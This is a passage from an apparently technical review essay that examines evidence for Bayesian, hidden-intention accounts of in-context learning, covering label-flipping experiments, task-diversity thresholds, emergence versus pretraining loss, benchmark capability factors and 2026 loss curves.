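Other studies train small transformers on artificial tasks and compare their output with the exact answer. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) gave every sequence a new code that randomly mapped 20 symbols one-to-one onto 20 others. The model saw some symbols with their translations and had to predict the next translation. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such codes and training used 100,000, so memorising them was no help. A transformer with 2.7 million parameters came within 0.0008 nats of the exact posterior. The task is less demanding than it sounds, because the correct posterior gives equal probability to every translation not yet used, and a model can match it by excluding the used ones.

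The results of their other test are harder to explain without Bayesian inference. Each sequence came from a new five-state hidden Markov model, described at the start of the sequence, and the network had to track the probable state as tokens arrived. On average, its predictions were within 0.0001 nats of the exact Bayesian ones.

Agarwal and colleagues also argue that LSTMs can't follow hidden states that change over time. This seems at odds with Xie and colleagues' results, in which an LSTM trained on hidden Markov models learned in context better than the transformers did. The results may differ because Xie and colleagues' LSTM had to learn only five fixed models, whereas Agarwal and colleagues used a new one for every sequence.

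Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, asked whether Bayes' rule also predicts a transformer's mistakes. Their Bayesian predictor is given the process that generates the training sequences but not the settings used for any particular sequence. In one family of sequences, each token stands for a pair of values, and each value changes according to its own table of probabilities. They trained a transformer on these sequences and then scrambled the tokens, so that the independence it had learned no longer held. They had calculated beforehand that a Bayesian predictor would keep losing about 2.24 bits per token however long the sequence became. After 1,024 tokens, the exact Bayesian predictor was losing 2.30 bits per token and the transformer 2.31.

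In another test, they replaced one or both of the tables partway through a sequence. The theory predicts that replacing both should add 0.345 bits of loss, twice as much as replacing one, and the transformer's extra loss was 0.350 bits. This is the most convincing evidence so far that transformers can behave like Bayesian predictors. If the transformer resembled a Bayesian predictor only on familiar data, there would be no particular reason for its loss to increase by the predicted amount on unfamiliar data.

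Transformers can also learn a prior from the prompt. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) gave a small transformer 20 complete datasets, followed by one it had to predict. All the datasets in a prompt came from the same prior, which varied between prompts. The transformer closely matched a Bayesian method that had the correct equations and inferred the prior from the same datasets. The transformer did better than that method when data were scarce and the prior lay outside the range used in training, because the method still relied on that range.

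### Which tasks does the prior cover?

A Bayesian predictor that has seen a limited set of tasks should treat every new prompt as coming from one of them. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found that transformers stop doing this once the set is large enough (*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*).

Each of their tasks was a list of eight weights, w. A prompt gave up to 16 examples, each with eight input numbers x and an output y, which was the weighted sum of the inputs plus some noise. The model then had to predict the output for a new input. Training used M fixed tasks, drawn beforehand from a normal distribution. Two predictors served as yardsticks. The memorising predictor is optimal for the training data. It averages over the M training tasks according to how well each one fits the examples:

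$$\hat w_{\text{mem}}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\,w^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}$$

Here Eᵢ is the total squared error of task i on the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The other yardstick is ridge regression, which is Bayesian too, but its prior covers every possible list of weights:

$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}}=(X^{\mathsf T}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\mathsf T}y$$

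For example, suppose each task has a single weight, the training tasks had weights of 1 and 2, and a prompt contains four examples with x = 1 and y = −1. The memorising predictor estimates a weight of about 1, the closest of the training weights. With σ² = 0.25, ridge regression estimates −4/4.25, or about −0.94, which is close to the −1 that fits the examples.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, their predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. The effect of training longer on the same tasks depended on whether the number of tasks was above a threshold, which lay somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Below the threshold, longer training made the model memorise more. Above it, longer training brought the model's predictions even closer to ridge regression, although the memorising predictor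 would have had a lower training loss.

Raventós and colleagues replaced each task in the memorising predictor with a distribution of similar tasks. Even with the best possible amount of smoothing, the transformers still did better than the predictor on new tasks, so smoothing doesn't fully explain their advantage.

The paper calls this behaviour non-Bayesian because it departs from Bayes' rule for the training tasks, but it follows Bayes' rule quite closely for the wider distribution those tasks came from. In Jiang's theory, a model improves by getting closer to the distribution of its training text, but these models could do new tasks because they hadn't matched their training distribution exactly. The result also supports the suspicion that Xie and colleagues' models failed on new concepts because they had trained on only five concepts.

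#### Memorising and generalising during training

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) found the same two kinds of predictor in this regression task, a classification task, and a task of guessing the mix of colours in an urn from the balls drawn. With an intermediate number of training tasks, transformers generalised early in training and later switched to memorising.

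To explain the switch, they apply Bayes' rule a second time, to the choice between strategies. The model's prediction is a weighted average

$$p\approx w\,M+(1-w)\,G$$

where M is the memorising predictor and G the generalising one. The weight w grows as M's lower loss on the training data accumulates, but M starts at a disadvantage because it is more complex. Suppose M saves 0.01 nats per training sequence but has a complexity penalty of 100 nats. It then breaks even after 10,000 sequences. If doubling the number of tasks doubles the penalty and halves the saving, breaking even takes 40,000. Wurgaft and colleagues did find that the time to the switch grows faster than the number of tasks. With three fitted constants and no access to the network's parameters, their formula predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training.

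On this account, a model with very many training tasks might start memorising only after an impractically long time. Raventós and colleagues suspect instead that such models learn differently. They trained small models for four times as long, up to 2 million steps, and those above the threshold showed no sign of starting to memorise, though a finite run can't rule out that they eventually would.

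#### Reading the prior from a model's own continuations

All these comparisons use predictions, and different beliefs can lead to the same prediction. In an example from Aswadi and colleagues, two weights must add up to about 1. One prior gives a posterior with a single cluster around 0.5 and 0.5. Another, which expects most weights to be zero, gives a posterior with two clusters, each with one weight near 1 and the other near 0. Both posteriors average 0.5 and 0.5, so they give the same point predictions.

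Their method recovers the whole posterior by having the model continue a prompt many times and working out the hidden cause from each completed sequence. They gave a transformer trained on coin tosses a prompt of 32 tosses with 5 heads. The proportions of heads in the completed sequences followed the exact posterior closely, and continuations of an empty prompt reproduced the prior used in training. With this method, they found both the task-diversity threshold and the switch from generalising to memorising. However, the method relies on the model's continuations having the right symmetry, which Falck and colleagues found lacking in large language models.

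#### Both strategies in one network

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked inside small transformers trained on loaded dice, regression and Markov chains. For each training task k they defined a task vector θₖ, the average shift that the task produces in the network's internal state after a long prompt. After a shorter prompt, the state h was approximately

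$$h\approx\mu+\sum_k\beta_k\,\theta_k+\nu$$

where μ is the overall average and ν depends on the latest token. The weights βₖ were close to the posterior probabilities of the tasks. This is task recognition much as Xie and colleagues describe it.

When the prompt came from a new task, the network could often still predict well, but the relevant part of its state lay almost at right angles to the task vectors. These new directions appeared only when training had included enough different tasks. A single network can therefore do both task recognition and a form of task learning. The description failed for sequences with a hidden string of nested brackets scattered through them, where no short summary of the past is enough. Natural language also contains a lot of nesting. Yan and colleagues also examined 12 pretrained language models and found that information about the task was concentrated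 in the middle layers. In one model, the weights on different personas changed with accumulating evidence roughly as a posterior would.

### The claim that survives, and the role of size

The strict claim, that a language model treats the examples in any prompt as interchangeable evidence about one hidden cause, is false for the models tested. There is good evidence for a weaker claim, that training on next-token prediction can produce networks that store something like a posterior and predict almost as well as Bayes' rule allows. This evidence comes mainly from small transformers whose training data had a known hidden structure. For large language models, it covers coin tosses, digits and a few personas. Nobody has compared a model's inferences about a writer's intention with the correct posterior, because nobody knows that posterior. Experiments that swap the labels in a prompt avoid this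 problem, but they test only whether a model follows its examples or its prior.

Even the weaker claim leaves open which prior a model uses. Jiang's theory also requires larger models to infer better, but few of these studies varied model size. Falck and colleagues included two sizes of GPT-3, but their clearest comparison across models shows the opposite of what the theory predicts. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 on coin tosses, and GPT-3.5 did worse than the larger of the two GPT-3 models. They suggest that later training to follow instructions may be responsible.

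Chlon and colleagues compared two Qwen models that differ mainly in size. After 256 coin tosses, the 14-billion-parameter model's predictions were 0.011 bits from the Bayesian prediction, about half the gap of the 7-billion-parameter model. But after four tosses, the larger model's averaged predictions were slightly further from the Bayesian prediction than the smaller model's.

Feder and Urbanke's experiments show the clearest gains with size. When the pairs behind the tokens were easy to identify, going from two layers to four with the same amount of training cut the largest gap from 0.124 bits to less than 0.05. In a harder version, the assignment of pairs to tokens changed with every sequence, and the network had to infer it. The table shows how much the network's loss per token after 1,024 tokens exceeded that of a predictor that knows everything about the sequence.

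| Predictor | Excess loss (bits) |
|---|---|
| Transformer, 2 layers (two runs) | 0.143 and 0.134 |
| Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs | 0.124 |
| Transformer, 8 layers, four times the training data (two runs) | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Bayesian predictor that infers the pairs | 0.038 |

The small network did no better than a predictor that doesn't use the hidden structure, while the large one had almost fully learned to infer it. Hidden-intention theories depend on this kind of improvement. But the larger network also had more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Four-layer networks performed in between, so these results don't suggest a sudden jump.

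In Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments, the larger model needed more training tasks before it began to generalise. Their four-layer model needed between 2,048 and 4,096, while their eight-layer model, which was also wider, needed at least 16,384. Making the small model deeper or wider raised its threshold, but widening the large one made no difference. A larger model can memorise more tasks, so it needs a more varied set before it learns a general method. On this evidence, adding parameters without more varied training data could bring a model closer to Bayes' rule for the tasks it has seen but make it worse at new ones.

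## Is it size, loss or learning from examples that brings new abilities?

Hidden-intention theories predict that larger models will be better at working out what a prompt asks for. Ordinary in-context tests can't check this, because a model given labelled film reviews can score well either by recognising a familiar task or by learning from the examples which reviews get which label. Changing the labels in the examples shows which of these the model is doing.

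### Random and abstract labels

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. They used 16 classification datasets covering sentiment, toxic language, topics and whether one sentence follows from another. They tested three model families: GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion parameters), OPT (350 million to 66 billion) and LLaMA (7 to 65 billion). They gave each model examples with three kinds of label.

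| Labels | What a good review might carry | What the score reflects |
|---|---|---|
| True | "positive" | recognition and learning |
| Random | "positive" or "negative", by chance | recognition only |
| Abstract | "0" or "1", with meanings reassigned for every prompt | learning |

The reassignment matters because even "0" leans towards "negative" in ordinary text. The prompts with abstract labels also left out any description of the task. In the researchers' definition, a model is only recognising the task if its prediction would be the same had the inputs and the labels come as two separate lists:

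$$p\big(y\mid x,\{(x_i,y_i)\}\big)=p\big(y\mid x,\{x_i\},\{y_i\}\big)$$

With random labels, accuracy was about the same at every model size and with any number of examples. Even the smallest models beat chance with eight examples, GPT-3 by about ten percentage points and OPT by five. With abstract labels, small models mostly did worse than with random ones, and extra examples hardly helped them. Large models did much better and kept improving with more examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate with abstract labels as with true ones, though the largest LLaMA model was not.

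Task recognition was already present at 350 million parameters and stayed flat as models grew, while task learning improved. This is awkward for Xie and colleagues' theory, in which examples only select a concept the model already knows, because the theory explains task recognition best.

However, the flat line may understate how much task recognition improves with scale. In a task with two classes, about half of the random labels are wrong. Wrong labels don't affect a model that ignores how inputs and labels are paired, but they will lower the accuracy of one that uses the pairing. Larger models might recognise the task better but also lose more accuracy to wrong labels, and these effects could cancel out. Using examples without labels would avoid this problem.

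Pan and colleagues caution that a large model may handle abstract labels by matching the pattern to something in its pretraining data, in which case task learning would be a more advanced form of recognition. Web text contains many arbitrary codes, such as survey responses recorded as 1 and 2. A hidden cause could then have two parts, the task and the code, much as Hahn and Goyal build new tasks from familiar operations. The experiments by Pan and colleagues can't distinguish this kind of recognition from learning in a stronger sense.

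### Flipped labels

A harsher test swaps the labels, so that every good review in the prompt is labeled "negative" and every bad one "positive". Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran this test on six two-class tasks, with 16 examples per class. They graded answers by the original labels, so a model that followed the swap perfectly would score zero.

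Small models mostly gave the same answers as before the labels were swapped. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, and that of text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 successor of undisclosed size, fell from 90.3% with true labels to 22.5% with swapped ones. None of the original GPT-3 models fell below the level of guessing, even at 175 billion parameters. The PaLM results are the best evidence about size, because its three versions (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters) had the same training data and methods.

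Jerry Wei and colleagues call this an emergent ability, and find it remarkable because larger models presumably have stronger expectations to overcome. But Bayes' rule can produce the same result without any new ability. Suppose a model begins by considering the usual labels 999 times as likely as swapped ones, and judges a review correctly with probability a. When it judges a review correctly, a swapped label counts as evidence for the swap. When it misjudges one, the label counts equally strongly against. The average evidence per example, in nats, is

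$$(2a-1)\,\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

The prior amounts to 6.9 nats. For a model that is right 90% of the time, each example supplies 1.76 nats of evidence, so about four are enough to overcome it. A model that is right only 60% of the time gets 0.08 nats from each example and would need about 85, far more than the 32 in the prompt. The larger model therefore overcomes the prior after fewer examples because it classifies reviews more accurately, even if both models weigh the evidence ideally. A hidden-intention theorist can accept the finding, but on this account the gain comes from greater competence at the task, not from a better method of inference.

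The same team also replaced the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar". Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters scored near chance, and only the largest did well. On hate-speech detection, PaLM's accuracy jumped between 8 and 62 billion parameters. These labels have no usual meaning for a model to override, but a model that can't judge the inputs will still score near chance however well it learns what the labels stand for. That would explain why harder tasks needed larger models, and why Pan and colleagues found a flatter rise on tasks like RTE than on sentiment.

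Further training on instructions improved PaLM's accuracy with meaningless labels. The smallest version gained 9.6 points and almost caught up with the ordinary 62-billion-parameter model. But with swapped labels, none of the instruction-tuned PaLM models scored below chance, as a model that followed the swap would. Training on tasks with ordinary labels seems to have strengthened their tendency to treat "positive" as meaning positive. Instruction tuning can't always have this effect, since text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned and followed the swap better than any PaLM model.

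Openly available models respond to swapped labels too. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with swapped labels on tasks where they did better than chance with true ones. All these models are now several generations old. The results are still relevant to which part of in-context learning grows with size, but the sizes at which abilities appeared are specific to the training methods of 2020 to 2023.

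### Do recognition and learning compete?

*Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tracks how the two abilities develop during pretraining. The researchers applied the random and abstract tests to 16 copies of each model saved partway through pretraining, and to the finished model. The models included six sizes of Pythia, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The researchers counted it as competition when one score rose between two copies while the other fell, and both changes exceeded one percentage point. They measured the intensity of competition by dividing the fall by the rise. For example, if task learning gained four points while recognition lost two, the intensity was 0.5.

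Wang and colleagues found competition in every model, in some for more than half of the intervals. Models with more intense competition tended to be worse at in-context learning at the end of training (correlation −0.59). In larger Pythia models, competition began earlier but was less intense on average, with one exception at 1 billion parameters. They suggest that a larger network can devote separate neurons to each ability. Huang and colleagues give a similar explanation for why wide networks keep rare tasks.

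The evidence that the abilities actually compete is weak. Two scores that fluctuate independently will move in opposite directions half the time. Larger models may fluctuate less from one saved copy to the next, which would lower the measured intensity of competition without any neurons switching from one ability to the other. An experiment that suppressed one ability and observed whether the other improved would provide better evidence.

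The practical result is more persuasive. The best copy for recognition and the best copy for learning usually came from different points in training. When the researchers combined the predictions of two such copies, the two small models outperformed a single model with more than twice their total parameters. Evidently, some of the advantage that size gives at in-context learning can be achieved in other ways.

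### Models of different sizes with the same loss

Jiang's bound depends on how closely a model matches the distribution of text, and the number of parameters doesn't appear in it. If the theory is right, a small model trained long enough to match a larger one's loss should have much the same abilities. The skill-by-skill account of Huang and colleagues predicts a difference, because the small model may have reached that loss by getting better at common text while still missing rare tasks.

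Du and colleagues, whose late rises on MMLU and C-Eval counted against the metric explanation, designed their 2024 study to compare the effects of size and loss. They trained models of three sizes on the same text, with the same vocabulary and architecture. They then tested copies saved during training on twelve English and Chinese benchmarks and plotted the scores against pretraining loss. Models with the same loss scored nearly the same, whatever their size. Smaller models trained from scratch on varying amounts of text followed the same curves.

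On some benchmarks, such as general-knowledge questions, accuracy improved steadily as the loss fell. On MMLU, C-Eval and grade-school mathematics, accuracy stayed near chance and began to improve only once the loss had fallen to about 2.2. Du and colleagues therefore propose defining an emergent ability as one that models with a lower loss have and models with a higher loss lack.

The definition explains why an ability can appear at such different sizes. If a task needs a loss of at most η, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives the smallest model that can do it after training on D tokens:

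$$N_{\min}=\left(\frac{A}{\eta-L_0-B/D^{\beta}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

A task with η = 2.0 on Hoffmann's scale requires about 13 billion parameters if the model is trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, as Chinchilla was, and nearly 200 billion if it is trained on 300 billion tokens, as Gopher was. Below about 140 billion tokens, the bracket is negative and no model is large enough. Plotting ability against parameters alone would therefore give different thresholds for the same task, depending on the number of training tokens.

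This is good evidence for the part of Jiang's theory about matching the text, but weaker evidence for the part about intentions, since any theory in which ability depends on prediction error would predict that the curves coincide. It also doesn't refute the skill-by-skill account. Exam questions and school mathematics are fairly common on the web, but two models with equal average loss could still differ in whether they learned the rare tasks that Huang and colleagues planted in training text. The larger transformers in GINC that learned better in context at about the same loss may be another exception to the link between loss and ability.

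#### Equal loss on which text?

Two models can predict one kind of text equally well but differ on another. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) compares one of the company's models with open models from other developers. The table gives losses in bits per byte of text (lower is better), a unit that doesn't depend on how a model divides text into tokens.

| Model | Private code | Research papers | Mathematical reasoning |
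|---|---|---|---|
| Magic V5 (about 10²³ FLOPs) | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.647 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.202 | 0.404 | 0.678 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.203 | 0.406 | 0.619 |

The three models have nearly the same loss on code and research papers, but their losses on mathematics differ by up to a tenth. On Magic's own scaling curve for mathematics, the gap between its model and Nemotron corresponds to roughly a threefold difference in computation. The losses on code alone give no reason to expect this gap.

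Du and colleagues avoided the problem by training all their models on the same mixture of text, so their thresholds hold only for that mixture. Doubling the share of mathematics in the training data would probably move the threshold for mathematical tests, because the same average loss would then correspond to a different loss on mathematics.

### Is emergence just in-context learning?

Most of the early evidence for emergent abilities came from prompts that included examples. *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2023), by Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, argues that the examples explain most of that evidence. On this view, a single ability to use examples grows with scale and shows up on many different tests.

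To test whether learning from examples explains the new abilities, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues removed the examples from the prompts. They ran more than 1,000 experiments on 22 tasks, using models with 60 million to 175 billion parameters. They also separated models that had further training on instructions, known as instruction tuning, from those that had not. Instruction tuning is a confounding factor because it trains models to turn a description of a task into an answer, which is the kind of thing being tested. The researchers regard it as teaching a model to use its in-context ability without being shown examples.

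Nearly all of the emergent abilities disappeared when the models had neither examples nor instruction tuning. The group attributes the few that remained to memory and knowledge of how language works, and reports no evidence that reasoning had emerged.

The controls show that a test score depends on the prompt as well as the model. But removing the examples takes away both information about how to do the task and any indication of what the task is. Since a purely pretrained model may follow a bare question with more questions, we can't tell from a low score whether it lacked the skill or misjudged what the writer wanted. The hidden-intention view predicts misjudgments of this kind, particularly with short and ambiguous prompts. Examples with random labels could help separate the two explanations, because they indicate the task without showing how to do it. In Pan and colleagues' experiments,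 such labels brought even small models above chance, but left large models well short of their accuracy with true labels.

Attributing emergence to in-context learning also leaves unexplained why in-context learning improves with scale. The theories of Xie and Hahn describe what an ideal predictor would do with examples, and studies of attention patterns suggest how a network comes to use them. The argument is weakest for recent models. The models near the bottom of OpenAI's loss curve solved open problems in mathematics, and no prompt could have contained examples of the solutions. Those models had extensive later training, unlike the ones that Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested, so their finding may well be right about the models of its time.

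### A general ability inferred from test scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. This suggests a different sort of latent variable, a general capability that researchers can't observe directly but can estimate from many scores. Psychologists infer general intelligence from many tests in much the same way.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) built on this idea in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected the scores of about 100 public models and compressed them with principal component analysis, a method that finds the few combinations of scores that account for most of the variation. Each model m in family f then has a short list of capabilities, S. In simplified form, they assume

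$$S_m=a_f\log C_m+b_f,\qquad \text{score}_m=\sigma(w\cdot S_m+c)$$

where C is training computation, σ is an S-shaped curve, and the remaining letters are fitted constants. Families differ only in how efficiently they turn computation into capability. This lets a forecaster pool data from many developers without training a single model. Several abilities with reputations for emerging suddenly turned out to follow smooth S-shaped curves in S, which the researchers could fit to weaker models and extend to stronger ones.

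#### Capability or size?

A strong common factor can appear even if no general capability exists. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. A factor analysis of the two would find one common factor, but it would reflect age rather than a shared ability. Likewise, if larger language models are better at arithmetic and, for separate reasons, better at translation, the two scores will rise together across model sizes.

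Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that a factor extracted from benchmark scores can largely reflect model size. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Kearns analysed scores from a public leaderboard of open models on the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult problems. Factor models of the kind psychologists use leave out the number of parameters, and the dominant factor they extracted was largely a stand-in for model size. The main component in the observational scaling laws had the same fault. That method also treats all variation in the scores as meaningful, including noise from mislabelled answers, so it overfits the benchmarks it was fitted to.

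In Kearns's alternative, a language model's size helps determine its capabilities, which determine its scores, up to measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared under this approach. By standard measures that weigh fit against complexity, the alternative described the data better than the psychological version, and it predicted scores on unseen subtasks more accurately than the observational scaling laws did.

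A high general factor is weak evidence of a general ability when the models analyzed vary widely in size. It can't show that capability rather than size brings new skills, because the analysis doesn't separate the two.

The capability factor also has little to do with hidden intentions, although both are latent variables. An intention is a property of a text, so it changes from one message to the next. It existed before anyone trained a model, and the model is supposed to infer it. Researchers infer the capability factor from a table of scores, and its value for a given model stays the same whatever the model is reading. Finding a single factor behind a hundred models' results therefore wouldn't suggest that any of them infers a hidden cause, and a model that tracked intentions perfectly might belong to a collection with no common factor.

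#### When the factor and the loss diverge

The research group Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, grew nearly twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. The change came around April 2024, roughly when developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning and on reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The index has no natural unit, so the exact ratio depends on how Epoch AI constructed the scale.

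Pretraining loss did not start falling faster at the same time, at least at OpenAI. The blog *Don't Worry About the Vase* points out that the company's published loss curve barely moved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's response to OpenAI, presents losses alongside scores on Anthropic's own capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
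|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was larger than GPT-4o and had a loss 0.028 lower, but it scored only ten points higher. The reasoning models o1 and o3 gained more with almost no change in loss. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also improved, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with nearly identical losses.

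Du and colleagues' finding that models of different sizes perform alike at equal loss therefore holds only if the models have had the same training after pretraining, or none. A loss threshold can describe when pretraining makes an ability available, but by 2024 the loss was no longer a guide to which of two finished models could do more. Kaplan accepts this narrower use of loss, calling it a good way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

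### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

The loss curve that OpenAI published in November 2026 begins to fall steeply at about the start of that year. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses of the company's released models and place the bend in February 2026. If lower loss brings new abilities, this steeper fall is the most important recent development in pretraining, and it would be useful to know whether larger models caused it.

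The published data aren't enough to tell which of these brings new abilities. The graph plots loss against release date and doesn't show parameter counts, amounts of training data or computation. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOPs. Even that plot wouldn't isolate the effect of parameter count, because training computation is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A large model trained on little text can therefore use as much computation as a smaller one trained on more.

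The curve's shape is also uncertain. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the losses may not be adjusted for this. If a passage has a total loss of 27 nats, a model that splits it into 30 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, and one that splits it into 27 longer tokens has a loss of 1.00, although both predict the passage equally well. An uncorrected change could hide real progress after GPT-4, but a change of tokenizer in 2024 couldn't by itself explain a bend in 2026. The test text is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the bend may be a measurement artefact, though Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that.

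#### Larger models, or better methods?

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong contributor gw offers an undramatic explanation for the bend. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and then in about March 2026 it finished a model known as Spud, which the company's president described as the product of two years of research. On gw's account, the company applied a backlog of improvements all at once, then trained successively larger models on computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim to know this happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation. If gw is right, some of the fall came from scale and some from better methods, in unknown proportions.

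Evidence from other companies shows how much computation better methods alone can save. Magic reports that it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's loss with about a fiftieth of the computation, which is roughly half of what GPT-3 used in 2020. The reduction was 48-fold on code and 127-fold on mathematical reasoning. The computation needed to reach a given level of capability has long been falling. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that it falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. These estimates are very uncertain, and relaxing some of their assumptions changes them by almost a factor of ten.

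机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs each to train, and often much less. That is at most 40 times the computation used to train PaLM in 2022. These Claude models include some that advanced the state of the art.

Such a limit still allows a wide range of model sizes. 10²⁶ FLOPs would train a model with about 900 billion parameters at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, or one with about 290 billion at 200 tokens per parameter, using 58 trillion tokens. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, N in the formula counts only the parameters in use, and the total can be many times larger.

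The losses of 2026 are therefore compatible with Jiang's claim that a closer match to text brings new abilities, but they provide very little evidence about his claim that parameters bring the match closer. Better data, better training methods and longer training also lower the loss. Comparing different companies' curves doesn't help separate these causes, because each company measures loss on its own code and only the slopes are comparable. Separating them requires a series like Pythia, whose models differ in size but share their training text.

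## Limits of the hidden-intention theory

Better measurements of loss wouldn't settle whether hidden intentions explain the gains from scale, because any theory that ties ability to prediction error fits the same measurements. The theory's hidden variable can also be almost anything, and text may not be enough to identify the real one. The theorems don't specify how large a model must be, and they describe a model that imitates its training text, whereas developers now also train models towards other goals.

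### A hidden variable for any text

Jiang requires only that the set of intentions be discrete and complete, with no duplicates. The set of all possible messages meets that description. So let the intention behind each message be the message itself. Every message then reveals its intention with certainty, the language is unambiguous by definition, and ε(x) is zero everywhere. The distribution for a reader who knows the intention becomes

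$$q(y\mid x,\theta_x)=q(y\mid x,x)=q(y\mid x)$$

Jiang's main result is that an exact model continues a message as if it had been given the intention. With this choice of θ, the result reduces to p(y | x) = q(y | x), which is just the assumption that the model is exact. The result would also hold for a language of random strings.

Other trivial choices of intention also work. The intention could be the first letter of the message, or all text could have the same intention. In an unambiguous language, the message always determines the intention, so knowing the intention adds no information.

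Jiang's model of longer texts is slightly stricter, because it lets each message depend on earlier ones only through the intentions. This rules out a single intention behind every message, since successive messages would then be independent. The model still allows each message to be its own intention, because the transition probabilities between intentions are then the probabilities of one message following another.

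Jiang could reply that the theorem covers every variable that meets its assumptions. If people have intentions in the ordinary sense, and their messages usually reveal them, then the theorem applies to those intentions even if artificial variables also meet the assumptions. This is a fair reply, but it depends on the claim that real messages reveal real intentions, and Jiang doesn't measure whether they do.

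#### Restrictions that give θ content

A hidden variable explains something when it could have failed to fit the data. If people choose from 1,000 possible messages, a table with the probability of every reply to every message has 999,000 free entries. If ten intentions account for the whole table, about 10,000 numbers are enough to specify how common each intention is, how one leads to another and how people word them. Most tables can't be compressed like this, so the claim that ten intentions suffice could turn out to be false.

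Another restriction is that a concept must be reusable across texts. Xie and colleagues assume that one concept produced all the examples in a prompt. In their account, a message can't be its own concept, because three different examples would then have three different concepts.

For an infinite exchangeable sequence, de Finetti's theorem supplies the hidden variable without anyone having to assume it. It guarantees a single distribution μ over θ such that, for every n,

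$$q(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int \prod_{i=1}^{n} q(x_i\mid\theta)\,d\mu(\theta)$$

Here θ has a definite meaning, the long-run frequencies of the different values, and μ is the prior over those frequencies. The symmetry can also be tested, for instance with the martingale test.

The theorem gives the hidden-intention theory only limited support, because it requires a sequence that could continue forever. If an urn holds one red and one black ball and both are drawn, red-black and black-red are equally likely, so the sequence is exchangeable, but no hidden cause makes the draws independent. If a cause gave red a probability of r on each draw, two reds would have a probability of r². Two reds never happen, so r would always have to be zero. The same argument would make the probability of black zero, but each draw must be red or black. A list of labelled film reviews could plausibly go on forever in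 any order, but the steps of an argument couldn't. Even where the theorem applies, θ is a set of frequencies, which need not match any writer's intention.

The most ambitious restriction is compositional structure, in which hidden parts combine into larger hidden parts. Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) tested a version of it on text in *What's in a Tree?*. They used "tree-grams", models in which neighbouring tokens merge into hidden nodes, which merge again until one node summarises the context. Training determines what the nodes represent. They trained these models on 529 million tokens of TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They compared the resulting loss with the loss on which several other architectures converged, which is probably close to the lowest possible for a given context length.

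The tree-grams matched this benchmark for contexts of up to about eight tokens, doing far better than older methods based on counting word sequences. With longer contexts, up to the 32 tokens tested, they fell behind deep transformers. Making the nodes larger kept reducing the loss, and Das and colleagues think poor optimisation might explain the remaining gap. Tree-grams also contain ordinary neural-network layers, so their results on short contexts can't be credited to the tree alone. Still, the general theory lacks a test like this one, which the hidden-tree idea could have failed. It passed on phrases but may have failed on longer passages.

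### Does text reveal the hidden causes?

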